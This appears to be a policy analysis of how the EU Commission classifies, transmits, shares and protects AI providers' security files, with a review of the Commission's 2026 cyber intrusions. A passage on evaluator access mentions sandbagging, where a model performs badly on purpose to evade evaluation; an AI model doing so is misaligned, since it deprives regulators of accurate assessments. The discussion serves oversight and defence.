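The published rules don't assign providers' security files to a level. *Recital 167*, in the AI Act's preamble, says authorities should protect trade secrets, national security interests and "the integrity of classified information", but it doesn't specify a level for any kind of document. The decisions on classified information don't mention AI providers. They do allow an originator to set a standard level for documents it creates regularly, so the AI Office could have an unpublished internal rule. A provider should ask the Office which marking applies before sending sensitive material.

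Parts of a file could meet the tests for classification. Under Decision 2019/1962, a document must be classified at least EU RESTRICTED if a leak could facilitate crime, and a leaked list of open weaknesses clearly could. The same applies if a leak could breach a promise to keep a third party's information confidential. Taken literally, this second criterion would cover most of what companies tell the Commission in confidence, leaving little for the sensitive non-classified tier. Officials presumably read it together with the general test, which requires some harm to the EU or a member state.

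The grounds for EU CONFIDENTIAL in Decision 2019/1961 include facilitating serious crime and substantially undermining the finances of a major organisation. Stealing the weights of a leading model is surely a serious crime, so there is a good case for giving this marking to a page that shows how to do it. The grounds for EU SECRET include serious damage to relations with another country. If spies used a leak from Brussels to steal an American company's best model, the theft could badly damage relations with the United States. But most single documents would contribute too little to such a theft to justify EU SECRET, and an official could reasonably choose EU CONFIDENTIAL.

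Generic precautions would meet none of these tests. A document takes at least the level of its most secret part, so one dangerous paragraph in the middle of a 200-page Model Report could force the AI Office to treat the whole report as classified. The rules allow parts of a document to have different levels if readers can easily detach them, so the provider should put that paragraph in a separate annex.

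When officials combine information from several sources, they also have to check whether the result needs a higher classification level than its parts. A table comparing several providers' open weaknesses, for example, would be more useful to a spy than any single entry.

### The case for and against classifying

The main advantage of classifying a file is that staff must keep it off the Commission's ordinary systems. If they follow the rules, a hacker who gets into email accounts or shared folders will find no EU RESTRICTED documents there. There should also be less to steal, because the Commission "shall not amass large quantities of classified information" and staff must regularly review their holdings and destroy what they no longer need.

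Classification also helps against spies who recruit people instead of hacking computers. Authorised readers have to report any suspicious approach. At EU CONFIDENTIAL and above, vetting may catch someone whom a foreign service already controls or could easily pressure.

Classified documents can still be stolen. The Austrian Parliament's list of papers for the Council's security committee includes a report on incidents and compromises of EU classified information in 2025.

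The burden rises sharply at EU CONFIDENTIAL. The AI Office is still hiring, and every newcomer who needed documents at that level would have to be vetted first. Trainees may not read classified documents at any level. Temporary agency workers and contractors who work in the Commission's offices can't either, unless the security authority makes an exception.

Outside experts may be harder to replace than trainees, since the AI Office may well need professional penetration testers to judge whether a defence works. The European Commission has a separate decision on classified procurement contracts, which covers every level up to EU SECRET. Under Decision 2015/444, a contract at EU RESTRICTED requires no clearance for the firm or its staff. At EU CONFIDENTIAL, the staff need clearance, and so does the firm's building if the documents go there. The Commission may give classified contracts only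 to firms registered in the EU or in a country that has a suitable security arrangement with it, which would rule out a good testing firm based elsewhere.

Classification would also make it harder to talk to the provider. Meetings would need an accredited room, with phones switched off for EU RESTRICTED and left outside for EU CONFIDENTIAL. A question that quotes a classified weakness is also classified, so an official couldn't put it in an ordinary email. The official could write "Have you repaired item 4?" instead, but that would hardly work for discussing whether the repair is any good, only for checking progress. Officials will probably ask fewer questions if asking them becomes a nuisance.

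If the Commission wants to fine a provider for weak security, it has to show its evidence to the company and perhaps later to judges. The company knows its own weaknesses, but its outside lawyers would want to read the Commission's assessment of them. Interpreters and translators would need security clearance if the assessment were classified EU CONFIDENTIAL or higher. The Commission can avoid many of these problems by declassifying documents it originated. By the time a case gets that far, the provider may have repaired the weakness, so there would be less reason to keep the assessment secret.

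For the few most dangerous pages, EU RESTRICTED looks like the best trade-off. It puts them on accredited systems without requiring staff to be vetted, so permanent staff could still read them after a briefing. It protects less against a spy who recruits an official. If a provider has built its defences to stop states, the extra protection of EU CONFIDENTIAL is probably worth the trouble for a description of the remaining gaps.

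### One list of weaknesses under three treatments

Suppose a provider answers a formal request with a two-page list of five weaknesses it has not repaired. Item 4 is a maintenance account that can read the model weights without a second person's approval. The provider expects to finish the last repair by 31 March.

An unmarked list is still sensitive non-classified information that only officials who need it should see, but there is no reminder of that on the page. An official saves it in a shared folder next to the provider's published summaries, emails it to two colleagues for comment and prints a copy for a meeting. All three need the list for their work, so nobody has broken the need-to-know rule. But the list is now in three mailboxes, a shared folder and somebody's briefcase. A hacker who gets into any of the mailboxes has the whole list, and after a break-in the AI Office would struggle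 to trace every copy.

If the list is marked SENSITIVE, with instructions like those of the prosecutor's office, it goes into a folder restricted to eight named officials. They know not to forward it, so fewer stray copies should appear. A hacker who had only the password of an official outside that group couldn't open the folder, but one who had taken over an administrator's account could, because the folder is still on the ordinary systems.

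Once the list is marked EU RESTRICTED, it moves to an accredited system, and the eight officials get a briefing before they open it. Ideally, the provider has not already uploaded it through an ordinary channel, because a copy left there would undo much of the protection. When officials discuss the list by ordinary email, they mention only item numbers. A hacker reading those emails would learn that item 4 exists and that people are worried about it.

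The marking can include an end date, such as "until 31 March", and the rules also allow an event to end the classification. The provider's confirmation of the last repair would be a better choice than a date, because if the repairs ran late, the list of weaknesses would lose its classification while one was still open. After that confirmation, the list could drop to SENSITIVE, because it would still show what kinds of mistake the provider tends to make.

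If the list is marked EU CONFIDENTIAL, the paper copy is kept in a safe and the registry logs everyone who receives a copy. If only three of the eight officials have clearance, the other five lose access until their national authorities have vetted them. If the vetting takes longer than the repairs, those five will not see the list until it is no longer useful.

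## Sending the file, and who may lawfully see it

The European Commission says that a provider "must use" the EU SEND platform to submit its Framework and Model Reports and its incident reports. Officials who receive this security file may later have to show parts of it to outsiders. A spy could then also look for a copy on the computer of each lawful reader.

### What EU SEND protects against

The Commission's competition department uses the same platform for merger and antitrust cases. According to the European Commission's *EU SEND* page, the platform supports encryption, checksums, two-factor login and traceability. A checksum is a short number computed from a file. If the file changes on the way, the recipient can tell because the number no longer matches. Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to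 log in. Traceability presumably means that the platform records who sent and opened each message.

The encryption and the second login step are sensible precautions against someone who taps the connection or impersonates an official. But a foreign intelligence service would more likely go after the computers at either end. If it controls an official's laptop, it can wait until the official has logged in and opened the file, then read it despite both precautions.

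The competition department accepts up to 4 gigabytes per transmission, in files of at most 100 megabytes. The AI Office's limits may differ, but these would be ample for documents and far too small for a leading model, since two terabytes of weights would take 500 transmissions.

### Keys, inboxes and leftover copies

The Commission doesn't appear to have said publicly who holds the encryption keys. If the platform holds them, an intruder who took it over could read every file on it. The intruder could not read the files if the sender's computer encrypted them with the recipient's *public key*, because only the recipient would have the matching private key.

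The manual for an older platform suggests that a provider should ask whether EU SEND requires encryption and who can read messages sent to the AI Office. The competition department used that platform, eTrustEx, until November 2023. In the European Commission's *eTrustEx* (2019) user guide, each channel between two organisations either required encryption with the recipient's public key or didn't require encryption. Everyone with access to an organisation's inbox could read all its messages, and some users could give others access. EU SEND may work differently. But if the AI Office has one inbox for all providers and everyone with access can read all of it, a spy with a single official's account could open every company's files.

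The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU bodies handle personal data, uses the platform itself. Its *Exchange of Information via EU Send* (2025) says the Commission has approved EU SEND for sensitive non-classified information, so a provider shouldn't use it to send a list of weaknesses that the AI Office intends to classify. Administrators can sometimes see a message's subject, sender and recipient, though not its content, so a subject line such as "Unrepaired fault in weight storage" could reveal a weakness to them.

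In the EDPS's setup, messages stay on the platform for 12 weeks. If the AI Office uses the same setting, an intruder would find about three of the updates due every four weeks on any unresolved incident. A Model Report that the provider updates every six months would be on the platform for a little under half the year. The platform keeps its security logs for up to 6 months, and some for 12. If the Commission discovered a theft 18 months after it happened, those logs would probably be gone.

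The 12-week limit does not affect copies that officials have already downloaded. They need the file for much longer than 12 weeks, and the Commission has not published where they keep it. A provider could reasonably ask which system will hold its file and how many people can open it, and wait for an answer before sending the most sensitive annex.

### Paper only as a last resort

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the European Commission's procedure for testing models and for cases that may end in a fine. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Article 14 requires documents to and from the Commission to be sent digitally. It allows registered mail only in exceptional circumstances that make digital transmission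 "impossible or exceedingly difficult", and hand delivery only when registered mail would not work either.

This is the wrong order for a two-page list of unrepaired faults. A courier could deliver the list in a sealed envelope without leaving a copy on any server, but a provider that merely considers the digital route unsafe would struggle to call it impossible. Article 14 lets the Commission publish technical specifications for how people send documents, so it could solve the problem by using them to name an accredited channel for classified material.

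Each digital document also needs a qualified electronic signature, which is based on a certificate from a supervised issuer. The signature links the document to its signatory and shows whether anyone has altered it since it was signed, but it doesn't keep the contents secret.

A document doesn't count as received if the Commission can't use it, can't verify its signature or finds malware in it, though the Commission must tell the sender and allow time to fix the problem. A provider that wants to add its own encryption should therefore first agree with the AI Office on how to deliver the key. It should also leave the intruder's software out of an incident report, even if the sample might be useful evidence.

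### What the Commission owes the provider

Article 78 of the AI Act governs what the Commission may do with the file once it arrives. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, did not change this article. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists changes to Article 77 and next to Article 95, with none in between. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also shows no edits to Article 78.

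The article, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page, requires the Commission to keep information confidential in order to protect trade secrets, investigations and national security, among other things. The Commission must also take "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete data as soon as it no longer needs them for their original purpose.

The Act also uses the word "adequate" for the provider's own security, and it is just as vague here. The AI Office checks the provider, but Article 78 names nobody to check the Commission. When CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, commented on the draft Implementing Regulation, it asked for a strong cybersecurity clause. The final version sets security conditions for outside experts but none for the Commission's own systems.

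The Commission can delay deleting the file by arguing that it still needs it as evidence, which weakens the duty to delete. The Implementing Regulation gives the Commission five years to fine a provider, and if the conduct is ongoing, the five years start when it ends. Each new step in the investigation restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court. An official could therefore argue in 2031 for keeping a security file from 2026, and the names of staff and suppliers in it could still be useful to a spy. A provider could ask the AI Office to delete those names early, since the Office would rarely need them to prove that the security was poor.

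The officials' duty of professional secrecy comes from Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It also covers members of EU committees and continues after people leave their posts, so an official who joins a provider's competitor can't lawfully share the file's contents there. The duty should deter gossip and careless remarks at conferences, but it is unlikely to stop an official who works for a foreign intelligence service and has already broken more serious rules.

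### Does "strictly necessary" apply to models?

Under Article 78, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk of *AI systems* and for exercising their powers under the Act and the EU's general law on product checks. In the Act, a system is a product such as a chatbot, and a model is the trained component inside it. A security file is about a model, so it isn't obvious that the limit applies.

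CCIA Europe assumes that it does. It says the article restricts the AI Office to what is strictly necessary for its powers, and leaves out the article's words about AI systems.

The other reading has some support in Article 91, which lets the Commission demand from model providers the documentation that the Act requires and any additional information "necessary" to assess compliance. Article 91 omits the word "strictly", and a lawyer for the Commission could argue that, as the more specific rule, it replaces the general one.

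CCIA Europe probably has the better argument. The words about AI systems qualify only the first purpose, and the Commission's powers under the Act include powers over models. Article 3 of the Commission's Implementing Regulation also applies this part of Article 78 to outside experts who evaluate models, which would make little sense if this part covered only systems.

The word "strictly" may make little practical difference. Suppose the AI Office asks for the names of the fourteen people who can read a provider's weights. The provider could reply that the number is enough, and "strictly" would strengthen that reply. But the Office could answer that it wants the names to check how the provider vetted those people. The Office makes the first judgement about what it needs, and a provider that refuses risks being wrong.

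The limit also applies only to requests. Providers send Framework documents and Model Reports under the Code of Practice without individual requests, so Article 78 does not stop them from sending too much. The duties to protect and delete still cover these documents.

### Who else may read it

Apart from AI Office staff, the law provides for several kinds of reader:

| Reader | How the information could reach them | Main condition |
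|---|---|---|
| National authorities | The Commission exchanges information with them | They must keep it confidential under Article 78 |
| Scientific panel, which advises the AI Office | The Commission asks the provider for information on the panel's request | The panel must give good reasons, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for its work |
| Appointed experts | They test a model for the Commission | They must be independent and follow secrecy and security rules |
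| Outside advisers of a company under investigation | They read the evidence in the case | The Commission must know their names in advance, and they must accept its terms |
| Regulators outside the EU | The Commission exchanges information with them where necessary | They need a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection |
| The public | Anyone eligible can request a document | The Commission can refuse on several grounds |

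Only the Commission may supervise model providers, so national authorities have no general right to a security file. They can ask the Commission to use its powers if they need help with their own tasks. The AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, must be told about certain measures against a provider, but this doesn't require giving it a copy of the file.

The Digital Omnibus makes sharing compulsory in one situation. It gave the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. When the Office brings in outside experts or auditors to help monitor such a system, it must share the resulting information with the relevant national authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the law. An auditor who examines a chatbot may learn how the provider protects the servers that hold the model's weights. That detail could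 then go to authorities in several countries, some of which may have weaker defences than the Commission. The AI Office would do well to keep its questions about weight security in a separate case under the rules for models.

The appointed experts may be the hardest readers to protect. Article 3 of the Implementing Regulation requires them to keep information confidential, observe Article 339 and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment. Before appointing them, the Commission must assess whether they have security procedures or can access them. It can dismiss them if their security becomes inadequate.

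The article doesn't require experts to have any particular certification or security clearance. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to treat proper security as a strict condition and verify it, instead of only taking it into account. The final text adds the word "assess", which partly meets that request. Providers can comment on an expert's independence and competence but can't veto the appointment.

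CCIA Europe also worried that one expert could evaluate several competing providers. This seems quite likely, because few people have the skills. Because of this shortage, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) proposed letting experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028, without restrictions based on their past ties. An expert who has worked on three evaluations might have notes about three providers on one laptop. A spy would rather attack that laptop than the Commission if a small consultancy owns it and nobody monitors it at night. Article 3 now gives experts the same duty to delete as the Commission, so they should at least not keep the notes for long.

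### Access to the file

Before the Commission fines a company, it must send its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The company then has a right to see the evidence, known as *access to the file*. Article 8 of the Implementing Regulation sets two levels of access. The company itself gets every document that the findings mention, with confidential passages redacted. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the company normally get all the documents on the file without redactions.

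The file might also describe how the accused provider's competitors protect their weights. To show that the provider's own protection is inadequate, the Commission might compare it with theirs and put their documents on the file. The provider's outside experts could then read those documents in full.

These advisers must not work for the company or pass the documents to anyone who hasn't signed the Commission's terms. They may use what they read only for that case and related ones. If an adviser takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, the adviser and the company must tell the Commission. The adviser must also give an assurance that they no longer have the documents.

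These rules deal with commercial misuse, such as an expert who sells a rival's method. They do less to prevent theft, because every firm with access to the documents may store a copy, and Article 8 sets no security standard for the firm's computers. The Commission can set a standard in its terms, or require the advisers to read some documents at its own premises. Reading on the premises is clearly better for any document that describes how to get at a provider's weights.

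CCIA Europe called the access in the draft overly broad and wanted to limit it to people with a need to know. The final Regulation still gives the advisers full access by default. This is reasonable, because a company can't defend itself against evidence that nobody on its side has read. In exceptional cases, the Commission may withhold or redact a document even from the advisers, if it first decides that the harm to whoever supplied the document outweighs its importance for the defence. A competitor's list of unfixed weaknesses would probably qualify.

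The Commission normally withholds its internal documents, which should include its notes comparing providers' weaknesses. It may still disclose information it needs to prove its case.

### How a provider can lose a confidentiality claim

A provider whose documents end up in a case against someone else has to speak up to keep parts of them from that company. Under Article 9 of the Implementing Regulation, this works as follows:

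1. The Commission tells the provider that others may get access to its documents.
2. It may ask the provider to mark the confidential passages. It may also set a deadline for justifying each claim and supplying a redacted version, with a short description of every passage removed.
3. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.
4. If the provider does comply but the Commission still wants to disclose something, the provider has one week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision, and must wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

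A disputed passage could therefore reach the other company in little more than two weeks. CCIA Europe considered one week too short for cases with many disputed documents and asked for extensions. The Regulation allows extensions of deadlines that the Commission sets, but the one-week deadline is set by the Regulation itself, so the provider probably can't get more time.

If a provider loses a confidentiality claim over a passage, the company under investigation can read it, instead of only the outside advisers. This doesn't mean that the Commission publishes it. If that company is a competitor, its own engineers may see the passage, and the provider has no say over how they store it.

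The short descriptions need care too. A provider that describes a redacted passage as "account exempt from two-person approval" reveals that such an account exists. "Details of access controls" reveals much less, though an official may reject it as too vague.

Anyone who voluntarily supplies a document for a case also agrees that others may get access to it under Article 8. A provider that wants to help the Commission investigate a competitor is therefore probably better off waiting for a formal request. It is less clear what happens to a Model Report that the provider sent a year earlier under the Code. Article 9 covers documents that the Commission obtained for proceedings it has opened, but the provider sent the report for routine supervision. It is also unclear whether the report counts as voluntarily supplied, because the Code is voluntary but the provider used the report to show that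 it was meeting a binding duty. The provider could ask the Commission to confirm that it will get the chance to redact the report before anyone else sees it.

### Requests from the public

Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right to request documents that EU institutions have written or received. Under the Commission's current rules, only EU citizens and people or organisations based in a member state can make a request, but a foreign intelligence service could easily find someone eligible to ask on its behalf.

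A public access request is unlikely to produce a security file. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm public security or commercial interests, among other grounds, and both of these should cover a description of how to reach a model's weights. In principle, however, an official has to examine each document separately and apply the exceptions narrowly. A request for a whole file could therefore mean reviewing hundreds of pages, and one badly redacted paragraph would be enough to reveal a weakness.

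EU courts have accepted *presumptions of confidentiality* in some areas, which make it easier for the Commission to refuse requests for documents. In an antitrust investigation, for example, the Commission may presume that releasing any of the documents would do harm. It can then refuse a request without examining each one, unless the requester rebuts the presumption or shows an overriding public interest.

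In December 2024, the Commission adopted a formal list of procedures whose documents are presumed to need secrecy. According to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, the list includes procedures under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's main laws on large online platforms. The campaign group objects that no court had established such a presumption for those laws, and argues that requesters now have to disprove the need for secrecy without having seen the documents.

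In 2024 the group itself asked for documents from merger cases, including some about its own communications with the Commission, and the Commission refused to release any of them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has since opened an inquiry into two kinds of refusal in merger cases.

The Commission will probably treat AI Act investigations similarly. Privacy International found internal guidance under which the Commission refuses access during some kinds of investigation even where the courts haven't yet recognised a presumption. The AI Act's procedures resemble those for online platforms, so officials could easily extend the practice.

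A presumption would add little protection for the most dangerous pages of a security file, because the ordinary exceptions already cover them. It would mainly affect harmless documents, such as a letter showing that the AI Office asked about security and waited five months for an answer. The public has good reason to want that letter, and a spy would learn almost nothing from it. The critics' objection is therefore compatible with keeping the file itself strictly secret.

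Public access and security conflict more over deletion. Privacy International criticises a rule that automatically deletes messages on officials' work phones, because the public can't request a message that no longer exists. But deletion also prevents spies from stealing the message later. If an official has discussed an unfixed security weakness by text message, early deletion is probably safer, provided that someone first records any decision in the proper file.

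### Testing the model with the logs switched off

The Commission may also demand access to the model itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the provider complies when the documents aren't enough. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office must first consult the AI Board and give reasons for its request. Compliance includes the duty to protect the weights, so evaluators could in principle check whether the defences described in the security file exist.

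Under Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation, this access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it may include the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. Someone who steals an evaluator's login may therefore get into the provider's systems without the break-in that a stolen security file would still require.

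One argument for deep access is that evaluators who can only ask a model questions may not notice if it performs badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Uuk cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR warned that its setup wasn't robust to sandbagging. Access to the model's internals gives evaluators a better chance of detecting it.

The most controversial part of Article 2 lets the Commission make a provider disable logs that could record what the evaluators do. Suppose officials ask a model 300 questions about making a nerve agent. A provider that reads the logs could retrain the model so that it refuses those questions but still answers slightly different ones. The model would then pass a second test without being any safer. Uuk supports the power for this reason.

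But security teams also use logs to notice intruders. If an attacker steals an evaluator's password and the provider has stopped recording that account, the theft may leave no trace. The attacker could copy two terabytes of weights in a single night, since that takes about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. An attacker who got in some other way would also want to find this account, because it would be the safest one to use. Afterwards, the provider couldn't tell which files had been copied, or whether a thief had taken them or the evaluators had copied them legitimately.

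CCIA Europe argues that switching off logs conflicts with the provider's duty under the AI Act to secure its model, and perhaps with other laws that require records. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* quotes a draft under which the Commission could make providers "disable and remove" logging measures. The final version says only "disable", so a provider can keep the tools and turn them back on after the evaluation, but they still wouldn't record an intrusion while it is under way.

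The power applies only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, which leaves room for a compromise. The Commission needs to hide its questions and the model's answers. The provider's security team mainly needs to know when someone logs in, from where, and how much data leaves the network. A provider could stop recording the questions and answers but keep recording logins and data transfers, although login times would still reveal when the Commission was testing.

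A provider could also limit how much data the evaluators' account can send out, without recording what they do. Article 2 forbids technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, but a daily limit of a few gigabytes would hardly affect people who exchange only text with the model. If evaluators want to export large amounts of data from inside the model, the provider could raise the limit for a few hours while someone watches the connection.

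## Judging the Commission's defences from its record of cyber compromise

A security file ends up on the Commission's computers, whatever its marking and however it is sent. In 2026 the Commission disclosed three intrusions into its systems, and a foreign state may have carried out the third. There is no published report that an intruder reached the AI Office's files, but spies who broke into other EU networks stayed there for years before anyone noticed.

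### January 2026: the system that manages staff phones

On 30 January 2026, the Commission found traces of an attack on the central system that manages its staff's mobile phones. The intruder may have obtained the names and mobile numbers of some staff. The Commission said it had contained the attack and cleaned the system within nine hours, and that it had found no compromised phones. It didn't say how long the intruder had had access to the system.

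Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) connects this breach to software from the company Ivanti. A year earlier, an unidentified attacker had exploited two *zero-day* flaws (flaws with no fix yet) in Ivanti's phone-management product at an EU body, according to CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2026). CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for all EU institutions and agencies, didn't name the body.

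Even names and phone numbers can help an attacker, because some spyware can infect a phone without its owner tapping on anything, and the operator may need little more than the number to target the phone.

### March 2026: a poisoned security scanner

CERT-EU published a detailed account of the second breach, with the Commission's agreement. The breach began with Trivy, a tool that checks software for known flaws. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and the Commission received the altered version through its normal software updates. On 19 March, this gave an intruder a key (a kind of password for programs) to one of the Commission's accounts at Amazon Web Services, which hosts the public europa.eu websites.

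The intruder began searching for more keys the same day, then created a new key and attached it to an existing user to avoid detection. On 24 March, five days after the theft, the Commission's security centre received alerts about possible misuse of Amazon's APIs, a possible account takeover and an abnormal rise in network traffic. It told CERT-EU the next day and disabled the keys.

By then, the intruder had copied about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, which unpacks to 340 gigabytes. The extortion gang ShinyHunters published it all on 28 March and claimed that it included mail server dumps, confidential documents and contracts. When CERT-EU published its account, it had confirmed only that the data contained names, usernames and email addresses, and at least 51,992 files related to outgoing emails. Most of those emails were automated notices with little content, but some may quote messages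 from members of the public. CERT-EU was still working through the databases, so it could have found more since.

The data came from the websites of up to 71 clients of the hosting service. Of these, 42 were inside the Commission and at least 29 were other EU bodies. CERT-EU didn't name them, so it is unclear whether they included the department that contains the AI Office. Even if they did, a provider's Model Report is unlikely to have been kept on a public website.

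The stolen key gave the intruder management rights over other Commission accounts at Amazon, so the intruder could have moved into those accounts too. CERT-EU found no sign that this happened, and the Commission said the attack had not affected its internal systems.

Five days is a respectable time to detection, but the amount of data taken made this intruder easy to notice. A 50-megabyte security file would be about 1,800 times smaller, and copying it would hardly show up in the traffic. To catch an intruder who wanted only that file, the Commission would have to notice the misuse of the key itself.

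### October 2026: an attack with an AI tool

The Commission has revealed much less about the third attack. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 26 October after an initial investigation, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The public learned of the attack on 19 November, four weeks after the Commission detected it, and only after the news site Politico reported it.

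The attackers targeted internal personnel systems, according to Euronews' *EU Commission hit by large-scale cyberattack with data leakage unknown* (2026). The disruption reportedly lasted more than ten days and affected payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, so a service's outage doesn't prove that the attackers got into it.

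On 23 November the Commission added that the attack had exposed data on users of EU Academy, a website that offers people outside the institutions courses on EU policy. The data included names and email addresses, but Regnier didn't say how many people were affected, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). He also declined to say whether the Commission had the attack under control.

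Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) described the attack as still under way. Παναγιωτοπούλου's *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στην Κομισιόν* (2026) reported that an internal note warned staff to expect more temporary outages during security upgrades. Virkkunen, one of the two commissioners who sent the note, has been asking AI companies how they would stop someone from stealing their models.

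The Commission hasn't said how the attackers got in or how long they had been inside by 22 October. Politico reported that CERT-EU had identified their tool as ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026 that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit flaws automatically. According to Martin, the FBI warned in November that some intrusions with ARTEX had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. If the Commission took five days to notice such an intruder, as it did in March, the intruder would have privileged access for about 117 hours.

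### Was the October attacker a spy?

The Commission suspects a group backed by China, according to Euronews. The News International's *China-linked hackers suspected in major EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) retells the story and attributes the suspicion to the attack's sophistication and ARTEX's Chinese developers.

Neither reason is strong. Anyone can download ARTEX, and the FBI says both criminals and states use it. The tool may also make an ordinary criminal look sophisticated, since it automates work that used to take skill. *China-linked hackers suspected of month-long cyberattack on European Commission* (Oren, 2026) provides slightly better evidence, noting that Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike had linked the use of ARTEX to two Chinese hacking groups.

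The attackers' behaviour is more telling. Regnier knew of no ransom demand, and an extortionist would normally have made one within a month. According to the threat assessment that Euronews described, the attackers weren't after particular people or databases and seemed to be testing how deeply they could get into the network. CERT-EU calls this kind of activity *prepositioning*, which means gaining access now to use later. An intelligence service that wanted the AI Office's files but didn't know which server they were on might well begin this way, but so might one with no interest in AI.

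The Commission has not formally accused anyone, and Beijing consistently rejects such allegations. I think a state is somewhat more likely to be responsible than a criminal gang.

The News International and Oren also tie the January and March attacks to China. For March, this conflicts with CERT-EU's assessment "with high confidence" that the intruder got in through the tampering with Trivy. The security company Aqua Security attributed that tampering to TeamPCP, which The Next Web's *Hackers breached the European Commission by poisoning the security tool* describes as a cybercrime group. CERT-EU's account deserves more weight because it investigated the breach directly. According to Martin, officials have not linked the three incidents to each other.

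### What the Commission can say for itself

There is a reasonable case in the Commission's favour. As far as the public accounts show, its own staff detected all three attacks. It cleaned the phone system within hours and reported the March breach to CERT-EU within about a day. It then let CERT-EU publish a timeline showing exactly how the intruder got in, which many companies would have fought to keep private. Nobody has shown that any of the three intruders obtained a confidential document about a company.

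The Commission's silence in October is harder to defend. Regnier told journalists there had been "no hiding whatsoever" and argued that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a defence, but a weaker reason to hide the attack itself, because the attackers could see that applications were going offline. A provider could use Regnier's argument to keep its own defences out of a Model Report.

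Meanwhile, people who could have protected themselves didn't know they should. The main staff union complained that employees had learned of the breach from the press, according to Euronews' *Commission staff angered by lack of communication on cyberattack* (2026). CERT-EU had publicly warned about ARTEX on 4 November and said it was "highly likely" that someone had used the tool against the bodies it protects, but it didn't mention the Commission.

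AI providers were in a similar position. OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer the Commission's October questions about their security incidents, and may have described their newly rebuilt defences to it during those four weeks, while an intruder was in its network. Unless the Commission warned them privately, they had no reason to use a different channel until 19 November.

Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of "a data breach affecting Commission staff as a whole". This does not rule out a breach affecting some staff, and the Commission also said it had notified affected individuals, without saying who they were. Personnel records would help a spy who wanted a security file, because they could show who works in the AI Office's safety unit and perhaps who has money trouble or a sick child.

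### Spies in other EU networks

The known espionage cases mostly involve EU bodies outside the Commission, which have their own networks and security staff. These bodies include the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, and the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service.

| Who was hit | What the spies did | How long it lasted | Suspected state |
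|---|---|---|---|
| The diplomatic network linking the Council, member states and other EU bodies | Copied thousands of cables | About three years, until 2018 | China |
| The diplomatic service's office in Moscow | Infected at least two computers | About two years, from 2017 to 2019 | Russia |
| Six EU bodies, not named | Got in through an update of SolarWinds software | Up to nine months in 2020 | Russia |
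| The Commission | Aimed spyware at a commissioner and at least four staff | Unknown; Apple sent warnings in November 2021 | None named |
| The European Parliament | Used a member's aide to collect documents | More than four years, until 2024 | China |

The New York Times reported the theft of the cables in December 2018. The security firm Area 1 had discovered the theft and said the methods resembled those of a Chinese military unit. The hackers got into the network through Cyprus, where they tricked officials into giving up their passwords. The network was only as secure as its least secure member, and a similar risk arises when the Commission shares part of a security file with a national authority.

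Some of the stolen cables were marked restricted, the lowest level of EU classified information. Officials told the newspaper that more secret messages travelled on a separate system. Spies could therefore still steal a list of unfixed weaknesses marked EU RESTRICTED, which makes the case for EU CONFIDENTIAL stronger than it looks from the rules alone.

BuzzFeed News revealed the Moscow case in 2019. The diplomatic service confirmed signs of compromise on its unclassified network there. It had not told the public, and without the leak to journalists the case might still be unknown.

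The SolarWinds attack resembles the Commission's breach in March 2026. According to the US government, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to a widely used network-management program. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament in 2021 that fourteen EU bodies used the program and six of them were compromised. In both cases the victim followed security advice to install updates promptly. But the SolarWinds intruders published nothing, and their victims found out only because a US security company discovered the code in its own network.

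The theft of companies' confidential files from the EU also has one close precedent. In 2020, hackers stole documents about a Covid-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency.

CERT-EU's figures suggest that espionage is routine. In 2025, espionage and prepositioning made up 38 percent of the hostile activity it recorded, ahead of cybercrime at 30 percent. Where it could link the activity to a country, China accounted for 37 percent and Russia for 32 percent. These shares are rough, because only a quarter of the recorded activity concerned EU bodies. The rest concerned their surroundings, such as suppliers, partner organisations and the software they use. CERT-EU also looks harder for espionage than for most other threats, so it finds more of it.

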